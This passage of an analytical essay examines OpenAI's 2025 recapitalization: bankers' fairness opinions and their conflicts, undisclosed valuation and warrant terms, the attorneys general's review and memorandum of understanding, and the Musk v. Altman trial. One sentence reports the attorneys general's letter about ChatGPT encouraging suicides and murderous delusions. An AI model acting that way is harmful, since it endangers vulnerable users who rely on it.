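Banks also want future business. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Microsoft reportedly hire banks to renegotiate partnership terms* (2024) reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley both took part in a $4 billion credit line for OpenAI before they advised on opposite sides of its restructuring. A lender wants its borrower to be able to raise money, and the recapitalization was supposed to make that easier. Any bank on good terms with OpenAI in 2024 could also hope to earn fees from a later stock-market listing. These interests give a bank a reason to avoid an opinion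 that would stop the deal or annoy OpenAI's managers, but no strong reason to prefer 20% for the charity over 30%.

Disclosure rules help investors in public companies allow for such conflicts. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms, requires a bank to disclose contingent fees and its recent business with either side if its opinion will go to public stockholders. OpenAI had no public stockholders, and the charity's beneficiaries aren't stockholders, so the rule wouldn't have required a bank to disclose anything to them.

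The nonprofit's board could have avoided most of these problems by hiring a bank that did no other work for OpenAI and paying it a flat fee regardless of its conclusion. Even a $20 million fee would have been about 0.015% of the nonprofit's $130 billion stake. The board may have done this, and if so, OpenAI could easily disclose it.

### What studies of fairness opinions have found

Research on ordinary mergers is more favorable to bankers than their critics are, but it offers less support for the idea that a fairness opinion gets the client a better price.

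Kisgen, Qian and Song (2009), in *Are fairness opinions fair?*, studied mergers from 1994 to 2003, in which 80% of the companies being bought and 37% of the buyers obtained an outside opinion. Buyers with an opinion paid a smaller premium over the market price, and smaller still if more than one adviser gave an opinion. But investors weren't reassured, because the share prices of buyers with an opinion did 2.3% worse around the announcement, especially when the premium was high. Opinions for the company being bought didn't affect how deals turned out.

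The last result is the most relevant to OpenAI because the nonprofit was in a seller's position, giving up something it owned in return for stock. One possible reason is that most sellers get a fairness opinion routinely, so it doesn't change how they bargain.

Boards may also ask for fairness opinions mainly when a deal already looks troublesome, which would make the opinions look worse than they are. Liu (2015), in *Essays on Mergers and Acquisitions*, tried to correct for this using deals from 1996 to 2011. After the correction, opinions did not reduce stockholders' wealth and seemed to have a positive effect.

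Cain and Denis, in *Do Fairness Opinion Valuations Contain Useful Information?*, examined valuations that banks disclosed in mergers between 1998 and 2005. The sample contained more than 500 valuations, according to *Contrary to popular belief, investment banks do add value to M&As* (2012), a press release about a later version of the research. Buyers' banks valued target companies more optimistically than the targets' own banks did. Top-tier banks were more accurate than lower-tier ones, but accuracy was unrelated to how much of the fee was contingent. Share prices also moved in line with the valuations when companies published them, so investors apparently learned something from them.

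In his doctoral dissertation, *The information content of fairness opinions in negotiated mergers*, Cain found that sellers' banks got the value right on average.

Charles Calomiris and Donna Hitscherich looked for a different sign of corruption in cash tender offers, in which a buyer offers stockholders cash for their shares. They found that sellers' banks with mostly fixed fees didn't get higher prices for their clients, though higher prices would be expected if contingent fees tempted banks to accept a low price. They also found no evidence that banks favored buyers they had worked for before.

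The main contrary evidence is a study published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, which found that the discount rates used by sellers' banks shifted in the direction that supported the negotiated price. Banks could do this and still be accurate on average if negotiated prices are usually about right, but they would fail to warn a client in the unusual case where the price is wrong.

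All of this research concerns publicly traded companies. A bank that greatly undervalued such a company would risk its reputation, because anyone could immediately compare its valuation with the share price. The nonprofit's residual profit right never had a market price, and the recapitalization abolished it, so nobody will learn what it would have paid. The findings about accuracy and contingent fees are therefore only limited reassurance about OpenAI.

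### The record an opinion creates

Fairness opinions can be useful even if they don't raise the price. Directors and managers know much more about a deal than the people whose property they are trading, and *Value of Fairness Opinions in US Mergers and Acquisitions, 1980-2003* (Bowers and Latham, 2004) starts from this problem of unequal information. A board that asks for an opinion has to hear a presentation about value and can ask why the bank chose its discount rate. A judge can later examine the bank's slides.

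*Southern Peru*, a Delaware case about a conflicted mining deal, supports both the critics and the defenders. Grupo México controlled Southern Peru Copper and wanted it to buy a private company, Minera México, for about $3.1 billion of Southern Peru's stock. A special committee hired Goldman Sachs, whose early analysis put Minera's value far below that. The committee and its bankers then switched to comparing the relative values of the two companies, rather than insisting on a much lower price. The comparison made Southern Peru's shares look less valuable than their market price, and Goldman gave an opinion that the deal was fair. In 2011 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the deal was unfair, and the damages came to about $2 billion with interest.

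A leading bank's formal opinion to a special committee did not prevent a very bad deal. But because Goldman's earlier presentations were in the record, the judge could see how the committee had persuaded itself to accept the price.

The same would be true of whatever the nonprofit's advisers showed its board in 2025. Their presentations should include the probability they assigned to profits above the caps, or an equivalent assumption. An outsider could learn more from that figure than from a fairness opinion.

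## What was disclosed about the valuation

OpenAI has published the size of the nonprofit's stake but not the reasoning behind it, so outsiders can't check the most important assumption, which is how likely OpenAI was to earn profits above the old caps. A public company whose insiders had a similar conflict would usually have had to disclose much more.

### What public stockholders are told

When a Delaware company's directors ask stockholders to vote on a deal or sell their shares, they must disclose every fact that a reasonable stockholder would consider important. The Delaware Court of Chancery applied that duty to bankers' work in *In re Pure Resources* (2002). Unocal, an oil company, owned 65% of Pure Resources and offered its own stock for the rest. A committee of Pure's directors advised against accepting, but stockholders hadn't seen the bankers' analysis behind that advice. The court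 held that stockholders were entitled to "a fair summary of the substantive work" the bankers had done, and the omission was one reason it halted the offer.

A fair summary of a bank's valuation normally gives each method the bank used, the main inputs, such as discount rates, and the resulting range of values. The Delaware Supreme Court said in *Skeen v. Jo-Ann Stores* (2000) that the summary doesn't have to include everything a stockholder would need to redo the valuation.

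Federal rules go further when a company or its controlling stockholder takes the company private. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 13e-3, the company must state whether it believes the deal is fair to the outside stockholders, and why. It must disclose whether the directors hired anyone to represent only those stockholders in the negotiations. It must also publicly file any outside report or appraisal that materially relates to the deal, including bankers' slides. If the rule had covered the recapitalization, public filings would show whether the nonprofit had its own negotiator and what its advisers told the board.

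The rule didn't apply because OpenAI had no publicly traded stock. Delaware's duty of disclosure didn't help the public either, since it arises when directors ask stockholders to do something, and nobody asked the charity's beneficiaries to do anything. Delaware also lets stockholders, and the members of a nonstock corporation, inspect corporate records for a proper purpose, but being a beneficiary of the charity doesn't make someone a member. By default, the public gets the charity's annual tax return, Form 990, and has to rely on an attorney general for the rest.

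### What OpenAI published and what it did not

The following information about the terms is public:

- how the nonprofit, Microsoft and the other holders divided the PBC's stock;
- the $130 billion value of the nonprofit's 26%, which OpenAI says is "based on OpenAI Group's current valuation";
- the existence of the warrant, its 15-year term and its tenfold price condition;
- the statement that independent financial advisers advised the nonprofit's board;
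- the approval rights that come with the nonprofit's Class N shares, including an exception for some Class B shares that the PBC issues in acquisitions, as the MOU published by the California Attorney General shows.

These facts, which an outsider would need to judge the exchange, have not appeared in public:

- the advisers' reports, their methods and the ranges of value they reached;
- the profit caps in force in 2025, and what the advisers thought the profits above them were worth;
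- whether the advisers put a value on the control rights that the nonprofit kept or gave up;
- the warrant's exact target price and the number of shares it covers.

The control rights are also hard to value from outside because relevant contracts weren't public. The nonprofit's safety committee is supposed to have a contractual right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security, but Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about that contract by September 2026. The PBC's agreement to provide the nonprofit with staff and resources at no cost wasn't public either. Both were part of what the nonprofit had after the exchange and could be worth something to it.

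### What later documents added

The PBC's certificate of incorporation, which Delaware approved on the day of the closing, authorizes about 17.87 billion common shares and 5.52 billion preferred shares, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a post by an incorporation firm. These are the most shares the PBC may issue without amending the certificate, not the number it has issued. The certificate doesn't have to include the terms of a warrant, which is a separate contract. Not For Private Gain used the certificate for its analysis of the closing and still described the number of warrant shares as undisclosed.

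It is unclear whether the preferred stock affects the $130 billion figure. OpenAI says all equity holders now own "the same type of traditional stock", but bubbles.town, summarizing a Microsoft securities filing, reports that Microsoft holds about 27% "on an as-converted basis". That usually means counting preferred shares as if they had been converted to common shares. Owners of preferred stock often have the right to be paid first if the company is sold or fails. The authorized totals don't show who, if anyone, holds preferred stock, and OpenAI's description of the split doesn't mention preferred stock.

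Suppose, as an invented example, that investors with 10% of the company may take the first $50 billion from a sale instead of their percentage. If the company sold for $200 billion, they would take the $50 billion, leaving $150 billion for the other shareholders. The nonprofit, with 26 of the other 90 percentage points, would get about $43 billion rather than $52 billion, which is 26% of the full price. The difference would disappear at a price above $500 billion, because those investors would get more by taking their 10%. This possibility is a reason to ask about the terms of any preferred stock, but it isn't evidence that the nonprofit's shares are worth less than OpenAI says.

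Microsoft booked a gain of $10 billion, or $7.6 billion after tax, from the recapitalization in the last quarter of 2025, GeekWire reported. Microsoft called this a "dilution gain" in its notes for the following quarter (Microsoft). In these accounts, Microsoft records its share of OpenAI's profits and losses rather than the market value of its stake. It also books a gain if new investment raises the value of its share of OpenAI's net assets even as its percentage falls. Calculating that gain doesn't require valuing the nonprofit's old rights.

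The filings make Microsoft's side of the deal easier to judge than the charity's. Microsoft had invested $11.8 billion of the $13 billion it committed by March 2026, which outsiders can compare with the $135 billion its stake was worth at closing. The public has a figure for what the charity received but not for what it gave up.

The bank valuations in the *Musk v. Altman* exhibits concerned Microsoft's stake, and press accounts of the trial don't describe any valuation prepared for the nonprofit's board.

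Leaked accounts show that someone valued a warrant. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, Zitron reported from audited documents that OpenAI lost $41.55 billion in 2025 from changes in the fair value of "convertible interests and warrant liability". Zitron doesn't identify the warrant's owner or give separate figures for the two items. If it was the nonprofit's warrant, OpenAI's accountants must have had its share count and target price and chosen a way to value it.

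The most useful new document is the nonprofit's 2025 tax return, which lists $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of "rights" to OpenAI shares. The Chinese technology site IT Home, summarizing the New York Times story, calls the holdings equity and warrants, which supports the guess that the rights are the warrant. The nonprofit began the year with about $14 million on hand, according to the extract on Slashdot.

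Before the restructuring, the nonprofit already had a claim on profits from a company that investors valued at $157 billion. If the $14 million was its total assets, its books carried that claim at almost nothing. The claim had also produced little income so far, and the OpenAI Foundation's return for 2024 lists gross receipts of $691,271. The increase from $14 million to $167 billion between the two year-end balances therefore reflects a change in what the books included and doesn't show whether the nonprofit got a good deal.

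Three attachments to Form 990 could contain more:

- **Schedule L** covers a charity's dealings with insiders, including directors and companies they largely own.
- **Schedule N** covers disposals of more than a quarter of a charity's net assets, even if it received full value. It asks for the value of what the charity disposed of and how the charity worked that out. It also asks whether any director will become a director, employee or owner of the organization that received the assets.
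- **Schedule R** lists related organizations, major transactions with them and the method used to value each transaction.

Schedule N comes closest to what an outsider needs, because it could show a value for the old profit rights if the nonprofit treated the exchange as a disposal of assets. Even then, the nonprofit might be able to answer the question about method with a short entry such as "appraisal". Press accounts, including EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), give the year-end totals but not the contents of these schedules. Federal law requires a charity to provide its return to anyone who asks.

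In 2024 Transformer reported that OpenAI's tax filing listed no "controlled entities" as the tax code defines them. From this, Rose Chan Loui, who directs the nonprofit law program at UCLA, inferred that the charity probably had a right to no more than half of the company's future profits. At the company's $157 billion valuation, those rights would be worth at most about $78.5 billion. But a right that pays only after everyone else reaches a cap doesn't have one fixed percentage, so the inference depends on how OpenAI's accountants treated that right. The same article reported that valuation experts couldn't say whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion.

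A stock-market listing would force OpenAI to disclose more. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that the company had not decided when to list when it announced its confidential registration statement in June 2026. The public version must be released at least 15 days before formal sales presentations to investors begin, and it must disclose audited accounts, major stockholders and important dealings with insiders. It would probably include the warrant's terms, because buyers of the stock need to know how much the warrant could dilute them. They have much less need to know what advisers told the charity's board in 2025 about profit rights that no longer exist.

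### What an outsider can work out

The nonprofit valued its 26% stake at $140.2 billion on its tax return, which implies a company worth about $539 billion. That year-end valuation of its shares was about 8% higher than the one at the closing. Together, the shares and the $26.8 billion of rights were worth about 31% of the company.

That 31% is relevant to a complaint by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that a deal at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than 50% of the stock. Transformer's account of the restructuring presents the warrant as OpenAI's answer to this complaint. By the tax return's figures, the warrant closes only a small part of the gap. But the main disagreement is over the value of the old rights, and neither side has published a valuation that others could check.

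The authorized share count gives a minimum for the warrant's target. If the PBC had issued every authorized share, a $500 billion valuation would mean about $21 a share. It can't have issued more shares than that, so the price was at least about $21 and the tenfold target is at least about $214, though both could be much higher.

Working backward from the warrant's value to its size is harder. Suppose the $26.8 billion value at the end of 2025 came from a standard option-pricing formula, with 15 years to run, a 4% interest rate and a target ten times the share price. Suppose also that the nonprofit collects the amount by which the price exceeds the target on each share. The formula also needs an estimate of volatility, or how widely the share price might swing in a year. The table shows how many shares the warrant would have to cover under different volatility estimates, and what it would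 pay if the share price rose twentyfold. The figures do not account for dilution.

| Assumed volatility | Shares covered, compared with all existing shares | Payout if the price rises twentyfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 24% | $1.3 trillion |
| 60% | 10% | $530 billion |
| 80% | 7% | $360 billion |

Higher volatility makes each warrant share more valuable, so fewer of them add up to $26.8 billion. The published value is consistent with payouts that differ more than threefold in the kind of outcome the old profit right was meant for. The phrase "rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares" could also mean that the shares were worth that much at the current price. In that case, the warrant covers only about 5% of the company and would pay about $270 billion.

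The current size of the stake is also uncertain. In June, Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's latest valuation at $852 billion, 26% of which is about $222 billion. Not For Private Gain's later figure of close to $200 billion would imply a stake nearer 23%. Sales of new shares or rounding could explain the difference.

### Whether the details should be secret

OpenAI has good reasons to keep some of this private. Valuing the old profit rights requires forecasts of revenue, computing costs and future products, which competitors would want to see. During the talks, publishing the lowest stake that the nonprofit's advisers considered fair would have shown the other parties how little they could offer. The attorneys general could examine confidential material with their own advisers, and companies tend to be more candid with a regulator that keeps their papers private. Since June 2026, OpenAI's lawyers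 have also had reason to be cautious under securities law, because a company preparing to sell stock can get into trouble for promoting it early.

The negotiating argument stopped applying to these terms when the deal closed. The argument about forecasts is stronger, but public companies, which also have competitors, regularly summarize their forecasts when they ask stockholders to approve a merger. OpenAI could also remove the forecasts from the advisers' work and publish the methods, the range of stakes the advisers considered fair and the probability they gave to profits above the caps. A rival would learn something from that probability, but far less than from a product plan. The securities rules don't explain the seven months of silence between the closing and the June filing.

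Giving the attorneys general access to the valuation doesn't fully replace publishing it either. An official can see every document and still overlook a weak assumption, or decide that a doubtful valuation isn't worth a lawsuit. If only the conclusion is public, outside finance experts can't check the method and point out problems while the official still has time to act. Public-records requests are unlikely to make the valuation papers public, because California and Delaware both exempt many investigative files. No request is publicly known to have produced the papers.

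The case for secrecy is weakest for the warrant, because its target price and share count are terms of a signed contract and reveal no forecast or technical secret. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called on OpenAI to disclose the warrant's economics immediately. Ten months later, it published a list of eight topics for the PBC's first annual report. The list focused on safety oversight, conflicts and control, and did not include the warrant.

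## The review by the Delaware and California attorneys general

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, could demand documents that OpenAI kept from the public, and either could have asked a court to stop the recapitalization. Both decided not to go to court, after pushing OpenAI into changing its plan considerably, mostly on who would control the company. It is much less clear whether they also bargained over the charity's share of the stock, as an independent negotiator would have.

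### Why a state official speaks for the beneficiaries

The people a charity is supposed to help usually can't sue its directors, as stockholders can when they think their directors sold too cheaply, so states give that job to the attorney general. Tyler Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings can take the nonprofit's directors to court if they breach their duty to its beneficiaries. Both attorneys general can also subpoena documents, which Whitmer and the other campaigners could not do.

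The MOU first states that Bonta, too, has primary responsibility for protecting charities' assets, under California's law on the supervision of charities. It adds that he applies that law to out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California, "such as the NFP" (the nonprofit). Five months before OpenAI signed the MOU with this wording, its lawyers had declined to argue about whether California law applied, because they were cooperating with both offices. But the MOU uses Delaware law as the standard for the directors' duties. It does not mention section 5233 of California's code, which includes a test of whether a charity could have got a better deal with reasonable effort.

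An attorney general can also authorize a private person, known as a relator, to sue on the public's behalf. Elon Musk applied to be one, but California had turned him down by April 2025, according to OpenAI's letter to Bonta. Musk's ownership of a competitor may have been reason enough to refuse. The refusal left any suit on the public's behalf to Bonta's own staff.

Neither office had much experience with deals like this. A spokesman for Jennings told The Philadelphia Inquirer that state intervention of this kind "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals. Jennings therefore hired the law firm Pillsbury. Its team included litigators and a nonprofit specialist, and one of the team's leaders runs the firm's mergers and private equity practice, so the team could negotiate as well as sue.

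### How the review went

In a statement quoted by SFist (2025), Bonta said his office had investigated for a year and a half. The investigation would therefore have begun around April 2024, months before OpenAI announced its plan. In a letter dated 6 December 2024, his office asked OpenAI how it intended to move assets out of the charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025).

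Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI wanted to convert. Whitmer recalled that Jennings filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit around the end of that year to show that she was watching. The Delaware Department of Justice lists three aims for her review: OpenAI's safety mission had to come before the PBC's financial interests, the nonprofit had to keep control of the PBC, and the deal had to treat the nonprofit fairly, "both financially and in terms of access to OpenAI's technology".

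The review's first big result came in May 2025. Jennings's office says that OpenAI, after "engagement and prompting" from the two attorneys general, dropped its plan to take control away from the nonprofit.

In an April petition, a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations had asked Bonta to go further by blocking the restructuring, having the charity's assets properly valued, and distributing them to charities fully independent of OpenAI. The last request would have dealt with the dual directors by giving the assets to organizations that had none. OpenAI's lawyers rejected all three requests, and Bonta never required a transfer to other charities.

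Delaware was looking for a financial adviser at about the same time and eventually chose Moelis. In late May, Zeff (2025) wrote in *Delaware attorney general reportedly hires a bank to evaluate OpenAI’s restructuring plan* that an outside evaluation could delay the deal. If Jennings had no financial adviser before then, her bankers started more than seven months into the review and about two months after OpenAI had promised equity in writing to SoftBank's group. Others had already settled some of the terms by then, as happens when a special committee is formed late.

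Much of the review that autumn concerned safety. In September the two attorneys general sent OpenAI's board an angry letter about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions. They called the recent deaths "unacceptable" and told the board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

OpenAI gave California formal notice of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October, and both sides signed the MOU on 27 October. Bonta's office therefore had the formal proposal for at most 17 days, while the MOU requires at least 21 days' notice for certain future changes. The comparison is a little unfair, because the office had been talking to OpenAI for months and presumably knew most of the terms. Still, the short interval suggests that very little bargaining over the final package happened after the formal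 notice.

### What "no objection" means

Bonta said of his decision, "we will not be in court opposing OpenAI's recapitalization plan." An official who declines to object in this way promises only not to sue, usually on conditions. An attorney general who approves a deal, by contrast, certifies that it meets some legal standard. A judge who finds a deal fair has heard evidence from both sides, and under entire fairness the directors must prove that the deal was fair.

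Many accounts overstated the outcome of the review. Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025) called it an approval that followed a heavy lobbying campaign. Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) said OpenAI had agreed "to stay a nonprofit", although investors and employees now own most of the business's stock. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* complained that both attorneys general had "found this deal adequate on equity compensation", but California made no such finding in the MOU.

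The decision still helped OpenAI a lot. Even silence from an attorney general effectively counts as ratification under *Oberly*, and the two officials best placed to challenge this deal had now said in writing that they wouldn't. They could still act later, though. The MOU is a contract that OpenAI can't end without the state's consent, and a court in San Francisco can hear disputes over it. The MOU also doesn't affect anyone else's rights, so it didn't settle any question in Musk's lawsuit.

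### The wording on fairness

In paragraphs 1 to 21 of the MOU, OpenAI makes commitments about the new structure. In return, the attorney general promises in paragraph 22 that he "shall not object". He makes this promise in reliance on OpenAI's representations, including that the nonprofit is getting terms that are "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view".

The claim that the deal is fair comes from OpenAI, and the attorney general is relying on it. Mowshowitz reads the paragraph the same way in his line-by-line commentary on the MOU, attributing the representation to the board.

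Because OpenAI's representation uses the word "or", it would be true even if the deal was reasonable but not fair. A banker's fairness opinion normally concludes that terms are fair, and section 5233 requires a deal to be both fair and reasonable. The wording may be loose drafting, but lawyers on both sides had time to review it, and it is in the only sentence in the MOU about whether the charity got enough.

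The MOU omits the 26% stake, the warrant, and any valuation of the old profit rights. The attorney general presumably had these details in the documents OpenAI gave him, but a reader of the MOU can't tell which terms OpenAI was calling fair or what it was comparing them with.

The promise not to object has three conditions:

- Nothing material changes at OpenAI that would make its information out of date.
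- OpenAI has left out no facts that matter to the review.
- The nonprofit's board approves the recapitalization.

In paragraph 28, the attorney general also states that he is "expressly and solely relying upon" OpenAI's information and representations, and that he reserves all his rights. He adds only that he knows of no facts contrary to those representations.

That statement is some evidence in the deal's favor, because Bonta had advisers and had conducted a long investigation. If those advisers had told him that the old rights were plainly worth half the company, he could hardly have signed it. But the value of the old rights depended on the chance of enormous profits, which nobody can observe. An adviser who thought 40% was a better estimate might still have had no fact that contradicted 26%.

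The word "solely" makes the MOU weaker evidence that the price was fair, but it makes it easier for California to sue if OpenAI withheld facts. Suppose the nonprofit's bankers had told its board that a fair stake started at 30%, and OpenAI had left that page out of what it sent to California. The condition about missing facts would then fail, and Bonta could sue. If he had instead certified the price based on his own analysis, OpenAI could argue that the omission hadn't misled him. A careful government lawyer would therefore choose this wording whether the office thought the price was excellent or barely acceptable.

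Delaware may have tied its decision to the view of its financial adviser, Moelis, which California did not do with its own advisers. Whitmer, paraphrasing from memory, told 80,000 Hours that Delaware's statement of no objection begins with "something like" a condition that Jennings's financial advisers consider the economics fair to the nonprofit. The podcast's host then said that the attorneys general "had independent financial advisors who said that they thought that this was fair", but no published document quotes an adviser saying so.

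### What the concessions cover

*Not For Private Gain* counts 20 concessions, and its footnotes match most of Delaware's conditions to paragraphs in California's MOU. Sorting the MOU's first 21 paragraphs by subject shows what the two offices focused on.

| Subject | Paragraphs | Main content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mission, control and boards | 10 | The nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors, and most of them must be independent |
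| Safety | 5 | The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model |
| Reports, meetings and notice | 4 | Public reports every year, and regular meetings with the attorney general |
| Resources for the nonprofit | 1 | Free access to the PBC's research, models and staff |
| Location | 1 | Both headquarters stay in California |

Only the paragraph on resources gives the nonprofit something it would otherwise have to buy. If the nonprofit and the PBC disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. That rule is useful, but such a dispute is unlikely as long as nearly the same people sit on both boards. Another paragraph lets California hire experts to review certain later transactions, at the nonprofit's expense rather than the PBC's.

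Bonta's public summary has the same emphasis. He said he had secured concessions to "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose", put safety first and keep OpenAI in California. The first of these covers how the charity uses its assets, but not how much it should have.

The MOU also protects the nonprofit's control much better than its money. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, weaker Class N shares or a move out of the state. The MOU doesn't require advance notice of a change to the warrant, so the nonprofit and the PBC, which have mostly the same directors, could renegotiate it without telling him first. He might learn of the change at one of the regular meetings, and he could still sue under ordinary charity law. But the omission is odd, because the warrant is the nonprofit's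 only special claim on the kind of success that its old profit rights were meant for.

The governance gains are substantial if the nonprofit uses them. Not For Private Gain considers the safety committee's approval rights the most important change from OpenAI's original proposal. Mowshowitz, who is scathing about the money, is "reasonably happy" with the control terms and thinks they could matter more than the profits. But Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business.

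### Whether the officials bargained for the charity

Both attorneys general described their review as a negotiation. Jennings called it "long and intensive", and her office says she worked "to ensure the nonprofit's interests were well represented". Her bankers and deal lawyers were independent of OpenAI, and no one can show that the nonprofit's own board had such advisers.

The attorneys general could also credibly threaten to sue. Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy" about going to court. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could have hurt OpenAI, because SoftBank's year-end deadline was approaching and a delay of even a few months could have been very expensive.

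The nonprofit's share also rose above the 10% to 20% that 80,000 Hours gives for the original plan, although nobody outside the talks can say how much of the increase the attorneys general caused. Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, attributes the $130 billion entirely to OpenAI's rising valuation, but that explanation overlooks the higher percentage.

Whitmer found the review somewhat reassuring. He also mentioned reports that the nonprofit had its own bankers and lawyers. He thought it would be hard for the warrant to be "embarrassingly small" with so many professionals looking closely. He was less confident that the warrant would come close to replacing the profits above the old caps.

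I think the attorneys general bargained effectively over control, and readers can check this by comparing the December 2024 plan with the result. There are three reasons to doubt that they were an adequate substitute for an independent negotiator over money.

#### The limits of a threat to sue

A negotiator for the charity would have sought the highest price that the other holders would accept. An attorney general's strongest threat is to convince a judge that the deal is unlawful, and under *Oberly* that threat no longer works once the price beats the charity's next best alternative.

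If the old rights were worth the same as 24% of the stock, for example, Jennings would have had a good case against an offer of 20% and a poor one against 26%, even if the investors would have conceded more. She could still have threatened a delay to seek more. But an official who delays a $500 billion company while expecting to lose in court takes a political risk that a private negotiator doesn't.

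#### Other things the officials wanted

Bonta signed the MOU on behalf of the people of California, although the nonprofit is meant to benefit everyone. Six of the MOU's nine opening recitals describe OpenAI's ties to the state, including thousands of jobs, tax revenue and more than $1 billion a year in economic impact. The first commitment is to keep both headquarters in California.

The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI executives were discussing a move out of California if the restructuring failed. On the day of the closing, Altman wrote that he had told Bonta two weeks earlier that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. That conversation would have been around the time of the formal notice. Whitmer noted press speculation that California officials had taken the implied threat seriously, and pointed out that both attorneys general are elected and were dealing with an extremely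 valuable private company.

The legal experts Lovely interviewed over the course of a year kept telling him that OpenAI should have had to prove that the restructuring would advance its mission. He concluded that the attorneys general made a political decision rather than a legal one, because both had the power to block the deal and chose not to.

None of this shows that Bonta accepted a smaller stake for the charity in return for jobs. Delaware's three aims didn't include any benefit to the state, although its governor was pleased that OpenAI would "continue to call Delaware home". Some trades would also have been good for the beneficiaries. A charity whose mission is the safe development of AGI might sensibly give up several percentage points of stock for the power to halt a dangerous model, but it would have no reason to give up even one for an office in San Francisco. A negotiator with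 several aims can make either trade, and the public can't tell whether either was made because it sees only the final package.

#### The choice of comparison

Critics say the deal should not be judged against OpenAI's first plan, the comparison that makes it look best. Mowshowitz likens the deal to talking a mugger down from all of your money to half and calling that a good result. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both officials to reject the plan when the reported stake was $100 billion. Whitmer thinks the outcome is clearly better than the December plan, harder to defend when compared with the structure OpenAI already had, and bad compared with what OpenAI should have been. He said the December plan might have been an opening offer meant to lower expectations, but that he didn't know.

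Mowshowitz also questions whether the charity had to give up so much. He can see why new investors might insist on uncapped shares, but earlier investors had already put in their money under the caps, and he sees no fundraising reason to lift those caps. He also doesn't believe that people who invested at a valuation below $200 billion would ask for refunds when the company was worth $500 billion. OpenAI's best reply is that Microsoft, an earlier investor, could veto the deal and wouldn't have given up its other rights for nothing. That reply is less convincing for early investors and employees without a veto.

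He puts the charity's loss at more than $250 billion and thinks a figure above $500 billion is plausible, but leaves the full calculation to others. The lower figure implies the charity's old rights were worth at least $380 billion, or 76% of the company at the closing valuation. A loss above $500 billion is possible only if OpenAI was worth more than investors were then paying for it.

One part of this argument doesn't depend on guessing the chance of enormous profits. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the old caps added up to about $272 billion. If that was right, the nonprofit was entitled to at least $228 billion, or 46%, of a company worth $500 billion. The nonprofit's 26% stake was worth less than its old rights if the caps totaled less than about $370 billion. Counting the warrant lowers that threshold somewhat.

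The caps may well have been higher by October 2025. Mowshowitz thinks Levine's figure was too low, and OpenAI had raised much more money since. If the investors who put in $40 billion in 2025 had a cap of ten times their money, that round alone would have added $400 billion. The $500 billion price was also based on the caps being removed, so the company might have been worth less with them in place. But the total of the caps was set by contract, and both attorneys general could have required OpenAI to produce it. Moelis could hardly have analyzed the exchange without it.

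## The dispute over fairness in Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in a federal court in Oakland in April 2026. The trial is the only public proceeding so far in which witnesses have discussed the charity's side of the recapitalization under oath. Each side paid law professors for opinions, and the two groups of professors disagreed about whether OpenAI had treated its nonprofit fairly. But the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so neither the jurors nor the judge had to decide which professors were right.

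### How the recapitalization came into the case

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He claimed that this money created a charitable trust, which is a binding duty to use property for a particular charitable purpose. He claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman breached that trust by building a business that made insiders rich, and he accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning they had gains they ought to give up. Local News Matters reported that he wanted up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and Brockman. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reported that he also asked the court to unwind the 2025 conversion.

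A jury could have decided these claims without deciding whether 26% was enough for the charity. If Musk's donations came with conditions, OpenAI might have broken them years earlier, even if the nonprofit got an excellent deal in 2025. Musk could lose despite a terrible deal for the nonprofit if his donations came with no conditions.

Musk's lawyers used the recapitalization mainly as evidence of the breach, because it removed the profit caps. This argument clashed with the earlier order by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. At Musk's request, she had kept the decisions of the two attorneys general from the jury. After one of Musk's experts criticized the recapitalization, OpenAI asked to tell the jury about those decisions.

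Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported that the judge was annoyed with both sides and said, "We're in mud." Musk's team had told her that the recapitalization wasn't a focus of the trial but was now treating it as the crux of the breach, and OpenAI hadn't objected when the expert testified.

A lawsuit about the deal itself would probably have produced much better evidence, because the board's minutes and its bankers' slides would have been central exhibits. The parties in Oakland instead spent most of their time on Musk's donations, his falling-out with Altman and whether Altman was honest.

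### Schizer on the 2023 and 2025 deals

Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, questioned whether the recapitalization and a 2023 deal with Microsoft were fair to the charity. In the 2023 deal, Microsoft invested $10 billion and got a larger claim on OpenAI's future revenue. Both times, according to the report, Schizer thought the nonprofit had given up significant value without adequately evaluating what it got in return.

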